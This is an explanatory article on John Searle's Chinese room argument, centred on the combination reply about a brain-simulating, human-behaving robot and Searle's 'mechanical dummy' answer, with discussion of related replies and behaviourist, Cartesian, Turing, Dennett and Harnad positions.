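# The combination reply to the Chinese room: whether a brain-simulating robot that behaves like a human understands

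## What are the Chinese room and the first three replies to it?

The Chinese room is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) devised it to show that a computer cannot understand a language just by running a program, however closely its answers resemble a native speaker's.

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) set out the Chinese room argument and answered six objections Searle had met when presenting it to other academics. The fourth, the combination reply, describes a robot that behaves like a human and whose computer simulates every synapse (junction between nerve cells) of a human brain. The robot's parts all come from the first three replies.

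Searle's 1980 paper appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with comments by 27 researchers and his answers to them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. By 1991 the computer scientist Pat Hayes was defining cognitive science as the ongoing research project of refuting Searle. Searle died in September 2025, aged 93. Semafor's *‘Chinese room’ philosopher John Searle dies* (2025) describes the thought experiment as an argument that AI could never be conscious, which is much broader than his 1980 thesis about programs and understanding.

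### Story programs and strong AI

Searle took his example from Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who were writing programs to simulate the way people understand stories. People can answer questions about things a story leaves out. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, most readers will answer no. If instead the hamburger pleases him and he leaves a large tip, they will answer yes. Schank's programs gave the same answers because the programmers had given them a "script", a store of the kind of information people have about restaurants.

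Enthusiasts concluded that the machine literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it. Searle called the thesis behind both conclusions strong AI. It holds that running the right program is sufficient for having a mind, and is what having a mind consists in. He had no objection to weak AI, the more modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, for instance because they let psychologists state and test their hypotheses more precisely. He noted in a footnote that he was not attributing strong AI to Schank himself. He thought his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's work and would apply just as well to Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA and Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, two earlier programs that handled English sentences, or to any other computer simulation of mental life.

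People use words like "understand" loosely, so Searle had to say what he meant. We say that an automatic door knows when to open, or that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature. Searle regarded such statements as metaphors that come naturally because our tools serve our purposes. In his sense, a speaker understands her own language when she grasps what the words mean. Such understanding comes in degrees, and Searle said he understood stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. He thought his car and his adding machine understood nothing.

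According to Searle, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, wrote in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as that of human beings. Searle liked the straightforwardness of this claim and made it his target. He would not have thought the issue worth discussing if AI's proponents had claimed only that their machines understand in the way an automatic door does.

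Searle treats understanding as one case of intentionality, the property a mental state has when it is about something. A belief that it will rain is about the weather. Desires and intentions are also about things, but anxiety about nothing in particular is not. The term is technical and covers far more than doing things on purpose.

### Inside the room

Searle suggests that one way to test a theory of mind is to ask what it would be like if one's own mind worked as the theory describes. So he imagines himself in the place of Schank's computer, alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and is not confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or meaningless squiggles.

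The people outside first give him a large batch of Chinese writing. Then they give him a second batch, with rules for correlating it with the first. The rules are in English, which he understands. Finally, they give him a third batch with more English rules. By following these, he matches the new symbols with the earlier ones and works out which Chinese symbols to hand back.

The rules identify the Chinese symbols entirely by their shapes, and no rule gives a symbol's meaning. In the argument, calling a program "formal" means only that its rules operate on symbols by their shape, whatever the symbols mean.

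The people outside call the first batch of symbols the script, the second the story and the third the questions. They call the symbols the man hands back the answers, and the English rules the program. The man never learns these names. If the story is the one about the burned hamburger and one of the questions is whether the customer ate it, he will hand back the Chinese for "no" without knowing that anyone has asked him anything.

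Searle then supposes that the man becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside the room can tell his answers from those of a native Chinese speaker. The people outside also send him stories and questions in English, and they find his answers in both languages equally good. But he answers the English questions by understanding what the sentences mean, and the Chinese ones by matching shapes.

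The British mathematician Alan Turing had already used the idea of a person doing a computer's work by hand to explain what a digital computer is. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he described digital computers as carrying out any operation that a human clerk could do with a book of fixed rules and an unlimited supply of paper. Searle's man is that clerk, except that his rule book lets him hold a conversation.

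### What Searle concludes

Searle thinks it is obvious that he does not understand a word of the Chinese stories. Yet he has everything the computer has: the same input, output and program. If he can run the program without understanding Chinese, a computer can too, so running the program is not sufficient for understanding.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a compact version of the reasoning:

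1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The argument is the same whichever program the first line refers to. A more sophisticated program would give the man more rules, but they would still be rules about shapes. This is why Searle could use Schank's rather limited programs as his example and still draw a conclusion about any program written later.

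Searle is more cautious about the claim that programs explain human understanding. When he reads English, he may be doing more of the same symbol manipulation that he performs on the Chinese, and he admits that he has not shown otherwise. But he finds the idea incredible and says that nobody has given the slightest reason to believe it.

Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. He also accepts that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think, and he leaves open whether one with a quite different chemistry could. Martians, he says, might have minds even if their brains were made of different stuff. Any such system would need causal powers equal to the brain's, meaning whatever physical capacities of the brain produce mental states. He argues that a formal program does not supply these powers, because the same program can run on all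 sorts of material. Weizenbaum, for example, had shown in detail how to construct a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones.

### The Turing test, behaviourism and functionalism

The man's Chinese answers would pass the Turing test, but Searle disputes, among other things, the adequacy of that test. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion, so he replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.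 In the usual version of the test today, a machine passes if people cannot tell its typed conversation from a human's.

Searle calls the test "unashamedly behavioristic". The behaviourism that matters to the Chinese room is the view that having a mind consists in behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. On this view, "Henry has a toothache" means something like "Henry is disposed to moan and rub his jaw", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* uses the same name for both this view and a claim about method, made by psychologists such as John Watson, that psychology should study behaviour and leave inner states alone.

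Functionalism, which came after behaviourism and is easy to confuse with it, is the view that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal role, not its material. In a deliberately crude example from the same encyclopedia's functionalism entry, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause anxiety, wincing, and the belief that something is wrong with the body. A Martian with silicon states that played this role could be in pain. A behaviourist would mention only the injury and the wincing. A functionalist also includes the anxiety and the belief, because mental states affect behaviour in combination. For example, a person who believes that it will rain will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry.

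Strong AI is closely related to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. Supporters of strong AI think this role is played in a program, so they expect a computer with the right program to have the same mental states as a person, whatever the computer is made of.

### The systems reply

Searle labelled each reply with the places where he had come across it. He credited the systems reply to Berkeley, his own university. Its defenders grant that the man in the room does not understand Chinese, but they point out that he is only part of a larger system, which also includes the ledger of rules, the scratch paper and pencils, and the data banks of Chinese symbols. They say the whole system understands the story.

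Searle answers by having the man memorise the rules and the data banks and do all the calculations in his head. The man can even work outdoors. Everything in the system is now in him, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that the system therefore cannot understand Chinese either, because it is just a part of him.

Some defenders would then say that the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the two are not even remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese subsystem knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle".

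What grounds could anyone have, then, for crediting the second subsystem with understanding? As far as Searle can tell, only that it turns the right input into the right output by means of a program, so that the man can fool native speakers. But whether that is enough is the point in dispute, and he accuses the defenders of begging the question. He also thinks that their reasoning would let in far too much. There is a level of description at which his stomach processes information, and at which it runs any number of programs, and he takes it that nobody wants to say that his stomach understands anything. (Philosophers have nonetheless gone on defending versions of the systems reply ever since.)

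### The robot reply

People Searle met at Yale proposed putting the computer inside a robot, with a television camera to see with, arms and legs to act with, and the program controlling all of it. The robot would walk about, hammer nails, eat and drink. Unlike Schank's computer, they said, it would have genuine understanding and other mental states.

People find this attractive because most of us know what a hamburger is from seeing or eating one, or at least from hearing people talk about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the robot as learning in the same way, by seeing and doing as a child does, which the man in the room has no chance to do.

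Searle first observes that anyone who gives the robot reply tacitly concedes that strong AI in its pure form is false. If the robot needs causal relations with the outside world to understand, then cognition is not solely a matter of manipulating formal symbols.

Searle then denies that the body helps. Suppose that the room is inside the robot and the man replaces its computer. He still uses English rules to respond to Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the robot's television camera, and some of those he gives out make its motors move its arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. He is the robot's homunculus, the little man inside the head in some old accounts of the mind, except that the traditional homunculus knows what is going on. Searle's man understands only the rules for manipulating symbols. Searle concludes that the robot has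 no intentional states and moves only as a result of its wiring and its program.

### The brain simulator reply

The brain simulator reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley and M.I.T., starts from a program that simulates the actual sequence of nerve-cell firings at the synapses of a native Chinese speaker's brain while she understands stories in Chinese and answers questions about them. Schank's programs, by contrast, contained information about restaurants. The machine could run a whole set of programs in parallel rather than work one step at a time, since the brain presumably works in parallel too. Defenders of the reply say this machine would surely understand the stories. If we deny that, they argue, we would also have to deny that native Chinese speakers understand them, because the two would not differ at the level of the synapses.

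Searle finds this an odd thing for a supporter of strong AI to say. He thought the whole idea of strong AI was to explain the mind without needing to know how the brain works. On that view, the mind is to the brain as a program is to hardware, and different hardware can run the same program. He remarks that if AI researchers first had to find out how the brain works, there would be no point in doing AI.

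He then argues that even a simulation this close to the brain would not produce understanding. The man in the room now operates a set of water pipes with valves instead of shuffling symbols. When Chinese symbols come in, he consults his English program to see which valves to open and close. The pipes have one connection for every synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain, and once the man has opened all the right valves, the answers come out in Chinese at the far end.

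Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He answers the suggestion that they understand it together in the same way as he answered the systems reply. The man could in principle internalise the formal structure of the pipes and do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination, and he would be no closer to knowing what the story was about.

Searle argues that the program simulates the wrong things about the brain. It reproduces the formal structure of the neuron firings, meaning the order in which they occur, but leaves out what he thinks matters, the brain's causal power to produce intentional states. He uses the pipes to show that a system can have all of the formal structure without that power.

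## What does the combination reply claim, and what does Searle answer?

Searle heard the combination reply at Berkeley and Stanford. Its defenders concede that the systems, robot and brain simulator replies may each fail to refute the Chinese room, but they think the three together are much more convincing and even decisive.

Replies that fail separately can succeed together, just as two signatures can validate a cheque that neither could validate alone. Each of Searle's earlier answers may have worked only because the machine in question lacked something that another reply could have supplied. Schank's computer had never seen a hamburger. The robot could see one, but its program need not have worked like a brain. The brain simulator did work like a brain, but it took in only stories and questions.

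### What the reply stipulates

As Searle reports it, the reply describes a single robot and stipulates four things about it:

- It has a brain-shaped computer in its skull.
- The computer's program covers all the synapses of a human brain.
- Nobody can tell any of the robot's behaviour from human behaviour.
- We are to think of the whole robot as one unified system, and not just as a computer with inputs and outputs.

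Surely, the defenders say, we would have to ascribe intentionality to such a system.

Most of this goes further than the earlier replies did. The robot in the robot reply did something "very much like" perceiving and walking about, while this one behaves like a human in every way. The brain simulator reproduced what happens in a Chinese speaker's brain while she follows a story, and the new program covers a whole brain. The system has also become more attractive. In the systems reply it was a man with a ledger and some scratch paper, and Searle said he could hardly imagine anyone outside the grip of an ideology believing that a person and bits of paper might jointly understand Chinese. It is harder to make fun of a walking, talking robot in this way. (The shape of the computer seems to be there for decoration, since a computer of any other shape could run the same program.)

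The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that most defenders of the brain simulator reply had something like this robot in mind all along, because a brain normally gets its input from sense organs. It names Georges Rey, who argued in 1986 that it is reasonable to attribute intentionality to such a system as a whole.

The reply no longer mentions Chinese. Its defenders conclude that we would have to ascribe intentionality in general to the robot, not just understanding of a language. But a person can have excellent reasons for ascribing a mental state that isn't there, as when a good actor convinces her that he is in pain. Searle uses this difference between a reasonable attribution and a correct one.

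### Searle's answer in seven steps

Searle's answer takes up only a few paragraphs, and he doesn't number his points. They can be set out like this:

1. If we knew nothing more about the robot, we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to accept the hypothesis that it had intentionality.
2. We would accept it because of how the robot looked and behaved. The simulated synapses would have nothing to do with it.
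3. The hypothesis is about what is inside the robot. It says that the robot has mental states like ours, which cause its behaviour, and some mechanism capable of producing them.
4. We would hold the hypothesis only until we had a reason to reject it.
5. A formal program accounts for the robot's behaviour without the hypothesis.
6. Once we knew about the program, we would therefore give the hypothesis up and regard the robot as an "ingenious mechanical dummy".
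7. So strong AI gains nothing from the fact that we would at first have credited the robot with a mind.

Searle writes that he entirely agrees with the first step: if we knew nothing more about the robot, we would accept the hypothesis that it has a mind. He must have in mind people who have met the robot and know only how it looks and behaves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reads him this way. The defenders have already told us that a computer controls the robot and that the program covers a brain's synapses. If Searle meant that we would accept the hypothesis while knowing all this, he would contradict his own later steps, in which learning about the program makes us give the hypothesis up. His agreement therefore gives the defenders less than they asked for, because they wanted us to credit the robot with a mind while knowing how it works.

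In the second step, Searle says that the elements of the combination other than appearance and behaviour are irrelevant. Even for behaviour, he requires only that the robot act like a human "over a large range". Defenders of the brain simulator reply would object, because they regard the match at the synapses as the best reason to credit a machine with understanding.

The third step separates Searle from the behaviourists. He thinks that mental states cause behaviour and that behaviour expresses them, so when we attribute such states to the robot, we are guessing at a cause and may later discover a different one. If having a mind just consisted in behaving in certain ways, we could find the program inside the robot and still credit it with a mind, because its behaviour would not have changed.

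Searle says we would make this guess provisionally, "pending some reason not to" or "until proven otherwise". These conditions differ, because a reason for doubt is much easier to find than a proof, and Searle needs only a reason in the rest of his answer.

The fifth step contains two claims that are easy to confuse. Searle first says that we would not attribute intentionality to the robot if we had some independent way of accounting for its behaviour. He then adds that this would be especially true if we knew it had a formal program. He doesn't say why a program should count against intentionality more than any other explanation, but presumably he thinks the Chinese room has already shown that running a program is not enough for understanding.

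Finally, Searle notes that strong AI is a thesis about programs, and he cites Allen Newell's idea that the essence of the mental is the operation of a physical symbol system. People who credited the robot with a mind would be judging by its looks and behaviour, without thinking about programs. Searle infers that their judgment cannot support a thesis about programs.

### The mechanical dummy

To support the sixth step, Searle puts a man inside the robot again. Suppose a friend walks up, and the robot raises its arm and says hello. Anyone watching would say that it saw her, recognised her and wanted to greet her. Then we learn that the robot's camera turned the scene into symbols and passed them to the man. He compared their shapes with his rules and sent out other symbols, which moved the arm and produced the greeting. The man doesn't know that he is in a robot or that anyone has walked up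 to it.

Searle's answer to the robot reply concerned what the man understood, but here he asks what we would think of the robot once we knew the man was inside it. He says we would see it as a dummy, and the hypothesis that it has a mind would be "unwarranted and unnecessary". The only mind inside is the man's, and it has none of the relevant states. He does not see what comes into the robot's eyes, intend to move its arm, or understand anything people say to it or anything it says back. He intends only to follow his rules. In Searle's view, then, nobody saw the friend or wanted to greet her.

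One problem with the example is that it includes a man, while the robot in the combination reply has a computer in its skull and no person inside. When we learn that somebody is working a machine from within, we naturally look for the mind in him, as we would with a puppeteer. Margaret Boden made a related point about the Chinese room in 1988. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she objected that the man is a conscious agent, unlike a computer's processor, so Searle has us take the point of view of the part that carries out the program and we miss the larger picture. Searle could correctly answer that the man does exactly what the processor would do, but our reaction to the dummy may still be a reaction to finding a person in it.

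Jerry Fodor, who helped develop the computational theory of mind, made a different objection in his 1980 comment on Searle's article. He accepted that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. But he thought Searle was wrong about the robot, which might have beliefs about the world if it had the right causal connections to it. Nobody knew what the right connections were. A connection that runs through a little man in the robot's head is presumably a wrong one, but Fodor objected that Searle had concluded from this one failure that all connections would fail.

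The man's ignorance of what is in front of the robot also doesn't favour either side by itself, since both sides accept it. The same encyclopedia entry describes asking the robot in Chinese what it sees. It might answer, "I see you!" If we telephoned the man inside and asked him the same question in English, he would tell us about his four walls and his instruction books. In another case, the robot is gigantic and destroys much of Tokyo while the man goes on following his rules, and we would not charge him with homicide. The entry treats such cases as evidence that the robot's answers and actions belong to somebody other than the man, whereas Searle concludes from the same mismatch that they belong to nobody.

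In *Searle's Chinese Box*, Hauser (1997) doubts that any human being could do the man's job. Working on paper, he would be too slow to keep up a conversation. Working in his head, he would make so many mistakes that the program would almost certainly crash or produce garbage. Hauser is talking about the original room, but slowness and mistakes would matter even more in a robot that has to catch itself when it trips. He accepts that this is no objection if the room is only a counterexample to the claim that computation would produce thought in any conceivable circumstances. The difficulty matters more when Searle says how we would react to finding the man, because nobody will ever be in a position to find him.

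### What we would think and what is true

Searle repeatedly says what "we would" do, which may be a prediction about how people would react or a claim about what they would be right to think. As a prediction, it is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to a spouse of many years who turns out to be hiding a "silicon secret". Science fiction writers have imagined the horror of such a discovery, as in some episodes of *The Twilight Zone*. But the psychologist Steven Pinker mentions an episode in which the hero knows from the start that a character is an android and falls in love with her anyway.

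Hauser quotes Searle as writing that we "should" not attribute intentionality to something if we knew it had a formal program, but Searle wrote "would". This may be a small slip, or no slip at all, since "we should" can mean "we would" in slightly old-fashioned English. Still, "should" makes explicit the second reading, on which the claim is about justification, and Searle needs that reading. Whether people went on loving their androids or recoiled in disgust would not count for or against strong AI. Some of Searle's other words also concern justification. He says it is "rational" as well as "irresistible" to attribute intentionality to the robot at first, and that we no longer have any reason to once we discover the program. He therefore has to show that the program gives us a good reason to change our minds, not just that we would change them.

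Even if he can show this, it would not follow that the robot has no mind. If I see a light in my neighbour's window, I will assume he is at home. If I then learn that the light is on a timer, I lose my reason for thinking so, but he may still be there. Similarly, the robot might have a mind even if we can explain everything it does without mentioning one.

How much this matters depends on Searle's aim. Defenders of the combination reply offered our attribution as evidence against him, and to answer that, he only has to show that the attribution would be unwarranted once we knew about the program. If he also wants to use the robot as an example of something that runs the right program but has no mind, he has to show that the attribution would be false.

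Searle does make the stronger claim. After listing what the man fails to see, intend and understand, he says that the system made up of man and robot has none of these states either, "for the reasons stated earlier", meaning the reasons he gave against the systems reply. So in denying that the whole robot has a mind, he relies on the argument that the combination reply was supposed to refute. This is not circular, since he had defended that argument separately, but he offers nothing new to persuade someone who rejected his answer to the systems reply.

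Many people did reject it. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. He says everyone will agree that Mr. Hyde does not understand Chinese, but Dr. Jekyll does if certain other conditions for understanding are met. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ned Block and David Cole have compared the man who memorises the rules to a case of multiple personality, with two people in one head who know nothing of each other's languages.

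Daniel Dennett returned to the point in The New York Review of Books. Searle had complained that bits of paper add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett replied that nobody had said they did, and that the claim was that the whole system has powers that the man, as one part of it, lacks. Dennett had earlier said that he understands English and his brain doesn't, which Searle had found as implausible as saying that he digests pizza and his stomach doesn't.

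Searle's earlier reasons also fit the robot less well than they fit the room. The man in the room could memorise the ledger and the data banks, and then the whole system was inside him. He can memorise the robot's program too, but its camera, arms and legs will still be outside him, so Searle can no longer say that the system is just a part of the man. Searle would say that the camera only brings in more symbols and the limbs only carry out more orders, as he said in answer to the robot reply. That may be right, but it is a further argument.

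### Is zero times three naught?

Hauser also wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, in which he sums up Searle's answer to the combination reply as "zero times three is naught". In this summary, none of the three replies has any tendency to overthrow the thought experiment alone, so all three together have none either.

Searle doesn't argue this way. It would be a bad argument, because things that are worthless separately can be valuable together, like the two signatures on the cheque. He gives a separate argument about the combined robot, the one about the dummy.

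Searle also makes a concession to the combination reply. He had called the systems reply absurd and said that the robot in the robot reply had no intentional states at all. Now he says that people who knew only how the new robot looked and behaved would be rational to credit it with a mind. This is a real concession, since another opponent of strong AI, Stevan Harnad, refuses to make it. Harnad, who has defended the Chinese room against the systems reply, proposed a "Total Turing Test" that covers what a robot can do with its body as well as what it can say. The robot in the combination reply would presumably pass. But according to Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, Harnad also holds that no behavioural test gives us even probable grounds for attributing thought, because the only evidence of consciousness is private experience. Hauser thinks this view conflicts with Harnad's proposal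 of the test.

Hauser's arithmetic works better as a summary of Searle's view of what produces a mind. Searle thinks the program, the camera and the simulated synapses do nothing to bring about intentional states, even when combined in one robot. Hauser presents the arithmetic only as what Searle says "in effect", and he reports the concession in the next sentence.

### The other minds reply

According to the next reply, which Searle heard at Yale, we can judge whether other people understand Chinese, or anything else, only by what they say and do. A computer could in principle do equally well on the same tests, so anyone who credits other people with understanding ought to credit the computer with it too.

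The defenders of the combination reply hope to build a robot so much like us that we cannot help crediting it with a mind. The other minds reply relies on consistency and does not require a body or a simulated brain. Its defenders say that we already have a rule for crediting people with minds and must apply it to everything that meets it.

Searle thinks this deserves only a short answer. He says the problem is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. It can't be just computational processes and their output, because these can exist without the mental state. He adds that it is no use to "feign anesthesia", which seems to mean pretending, for the sake of a theory, not to have the inner states we all know we have. Cognitive scientists take it for granted that minds exist and we can know about them, just as physicists take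 physical objects for granted.

The distinction is sound. A doctor may know that a patient has an infection only from a high temperature, but the infection is not the temperature. Similarly, someone could accept that we know about other minds only through behaviour and still deny that a mind consists of behaviour.

But Searle's answer doesn't independently support the claim that computation and its output can exist without understanding, which he takes from the Chinese room. It is also a little odd for him to dismiss the question of how we know that others have minds, because he has just answered the combination reply largely by discussing what we would have reason to believe about the robot, first from its behaviour and then from its program. If the program can count against the robot's having a mind, it is fair to ask what counts in favour of anyone else's having one.

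Critics have thought Searle's answer too short. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that the evidence that a human understands may be the same as the evidence we would have about a visiting alien or a robot. Saying that we presuppose a mind in humans doesn't help, since presuppositions are sometimes false. Turing had worried about this kind of chauvinism. And if we presuppose that people have minds because it helps us predict their behavior and get along with them, the same presupposition might serve us equally well with computers.

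Hauser complains that Searle "curtly dismisses" the problem of other minds. Searle returned to it in 1992, but Hauser thinks he only repeated the traditional argument from analogy, in which I infer that others have minds because they resemble me. Hauser also thinks Searle weakened that argument by playing down behaviour as evidence.

Hauser answers the remark about anaesthesia in his part of Hauser and Rapaport's *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (2005). He says that people who give the other minds reply don't have to pretend to feel nothing. The reply only requires critics of AI to apply their own standard to people as well as to machines. If that standard is consciousness, each of us would have to doubt that other people think, because we can't check whether anyone else is conscious. We don't doubt it, and we shouldn't. Hauser concludes that we don't use consciousness to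 decide who thinks, and that critics may not bring it in just to disqualify computers.

This is a good argument against anyone who rules computers out because they are not conscious. It is less clear that it works against Searle's 1980 argument, which is based on a man who follows a program and doesn't understand Chinese. Searle later described his conclusion in terms of consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his original argument does not directly support this shift.

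Hauser's standard also leads him to conclude that his pocket calculator thinks. He reasons that calculating is thinking and that the calculator calculates. William Rapaport, a computer scientist who commented on the paper, accepted this only in a weak and unexciting sense of "thinking". Searle would have rejected it entirely. When McCarthy wrote that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs, Searle replied that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory that denies this is false.

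Still, Hauser and Searle start from nearly the same premise. Hauser holds that when a computer does something that seems intelligent, we have a provisional reason to credit it with the corresponding mental state, and he thinks the opposing arguments are too poor to defeat that reason. Searle says much the same about a robot that behaves like a human, as long as we have no reason to think otherwise. They disagree about whether finding a program inside the robot would be such a reason.

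## Could behaving like a human be enough for understanding?

Many people have expected more of behaviour than Hauser and Searle, who treat it only as a provisional reason for crediting a machine with a mind. The behavioural criterion is the rule that whatever behaves like a being with understanding is to be credited with understanding. It can rest on any of three claims:

- Behaviour constitutes understanding. Understanding a story is nothing more than behaving, then and later, as people who understand it behave.
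- Behaviour proves understanding. The two are different things, but nothing could behave in the right way without understanding.
- Behaviour is evidence of understanding, and other facts can outweigh it.

The claims differ on whether looking inside the robot could change our minds about whether it understands. Someone who thinks that behaviour constitutes understanding has no reason to look, since nothing inside could make a difference. Someone who thinks that behaviour proves understanding will conclude that whatever is inside must be capable of it, however unpromising it looks. Only someone who takes behaviour as evidence, as Searle does, can look inside and change her mind.

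### Rachlin's behaviourist reply

Howard Rachlin, a psychologist at Stony Brook, agreed in a 1980 commentary on Searle's article that a mind can never be a computer program, and said behaviourists had been saying so all along. But he thought it was just as wrong to look for the mind in the brain, as Searle did.

Rachlin regarded the combination robot as essentially a behavioural example. Given a story, the robot should not only answer questions but also laugh and cry in the right places and be able to tell when the story is over. If the story has a moral, the robot might act differently when it later meets a similar situation. The list is endless, so no finite number of tests could make us certain that the robot had understood. But Rachlin thought that only something it later did or said could show that it hadn't. If it passed all our tests, we would say that it understood, even if we opened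 it up and found a man translating Chinese, a dog or "a piece of stale cheese".

Rachlin was equally firm that a human brain is not enough for thinking without human behavior. He expected that if surgeons removed a normal adult's brain and connected it to a computer console with tape recorders and teletypewriters, the brain would work the equipment no better than a standard computer, and probably a lot worse. He called it ridiculous to say that this machine could think, since it could not behave like a human being.

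This is hard to believe, because we think a person can be completely paralysed and still be in pain or follow what the nurses are saying. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), counts paralysed people and isolated brains among the standard counterexamples to behaviourism. Rachlin might have answered that a mental state is a pattern of behaviour that takes a long time to unfold, so what the patient did before the illness still counts, but that would not help with somebody paralysed from birth.

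Rachlin came to place the main emphasis on time. *Making IBM's Computer, Watson, Human* (Rachlin, 2012) asked what else a computer that had won the television quiz *Jeopardy* would need to be human, and defined mental states as patterns of overt behaviour extended over time. *Our Overt Behavior Makes Us Human* (2012), his reply to four commentaries on that paper, compared the relation between behaviour and mind to that between notes and a melody. Other materialists identify the mind with a pattern of physical activity in the brain, while Rachlin identified it with a pattern in what a person does over months and years. He treated "I am angry" as a prediction about his own behaviour, which his wife might know better than he did.

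J. J. McDowell (2012), in *Minding Rachlin's Eliminative Materialism*, objected that this leaves out first-person experience. He thought a machine would need such experience, as well as complicated patterns of behaviour, before we could judge it human. Rachlin replied, in effect, that we should wait and see. He held that something is true if it is useful in the long run to behave as if it were true, and he accepted that his theory would fail if it did not lead to better ways of changing behaviour. But usefulness is a poor reason for a critic to give up the difference between understanding a story and behaving as if one did, because a theory that ignored the difference could still be very useful to a psychologist who works on behaviour.

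### Speech as proof

René Descartes distinguished thinking from behaving, but he took speech to be a sure sign of thought. In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he allowed that a machine might utter words, and even cry out when someone touched it, but he denied that it could arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. He thought that reason is an all-purpose instrument, whereas a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each thing it does. He concluded that in practice no machine could have enough of these arrangements to cope with everything that happens in life.

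Descartes treated speech as evidence of reason because he doubted that a mechanism could hold a conversation. His inference would fail if someone described a mechanism that could do so without reason.

Turing recognised that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was so unlike human thinking that the machine lost the imitation game. This objection did not worry him, because it would be irrelevant if a machine played the game satisfactorily. Block takes him to mean that passing is sufficient for thinking, though failing shows little.

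Some of Turing's followers went further and defined intelligence as passing the test. Block objects that it would then make no sense to ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, as if the test could never be wrong. In practice the test relies on a human judge, and human judges are easy to fool. Weizenbaum's ELIZA searched the user's sentences for key words, so any mention of a father might bring the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

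### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett's position, which is based on the intentional stance, is harder to place. To take this stance towards something, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. People regularly do this with chess computers. They say that the machine wants to protect its queen and knows that the bishop is a threat, and they can often predict its next move.

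Using the intentional stance only to predict behavior does not commit us to any of the three claims. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* points out that we can adopt the stance towards something without accepting that it has genuine intentionality in Searle's sense. We understand why Donald Duck is angry with the chipmunks who are trying to steal his pancakes without believing that he exists.

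But Dennett also held that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. This view is close to Rachlin's and far from that of Searle, who thinks a prediction can succeed for the wrong reasons.

### Conversation, or everything a body can do?

Whichever claim we prefer, we have to decide how much behaviour to require. Turing required only typed conversation, partly so that a machine's looks would not prejudice the judge. Harnad's Total Turing Test also requires the robot to do everything people do with their bodies, so well that nobody can tell the difference. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) gives several reasons for the wider test.

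People do far more than exchange messages. They also recognise things, pick them up and describe them. Too many different theories could explain only part of what people do. Harnad compares such a theory to laws of motion that apply only to some motions of some objects. Anyone could invent countless laws like these, and hardly any would lead to the true ones. Fewer wrong models will succeed if they have to account for more of what people do.

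Harnad suspects that language depends on the body. Many species can move about in the world without language, but he knows of none that has language and can't move about. Someone who tried to learn a language from a dictionary alone would only get from one meaningless string of symbols to the next, unless she already knew some of the words from experience. Harnad calls this the symbol grounding problem. He finds it hard to imagine a machine that could chat coherently about objects forever if it had never encountered any.

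Harnad's last reason concerns the Chinese room, where Searle could run the whole program himself. Harnad asks us to imagine Searle doing the same for a robot that seems to see. Such a robot needs sensors that turn light into something else, such as symbols. If Searle receives only the symbols, he isn't doing everything the robot does, so we shouldn't expect him to see. If he does the sensors' work by looking at the objects, he sees them. Neither case gives us a reason to think the robot doesn't see.

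By Harnad's reasoning, the man Searle put inside the robot is only a part of the machine, so the systems reply would be "perfectly correct" here. This is a significant concession, since Harnad otherwise thinks the systems reply is hand-waving. It matters for the combination reply because defenders of that reply insist on treating the robot as one unified system. But the concession only blocks an argument against the robot's having a mind, and doesn't show that it has one. Nobody thinks a bank's automatic doors see the customers, even though the sensor that opens them also converts light into something else.

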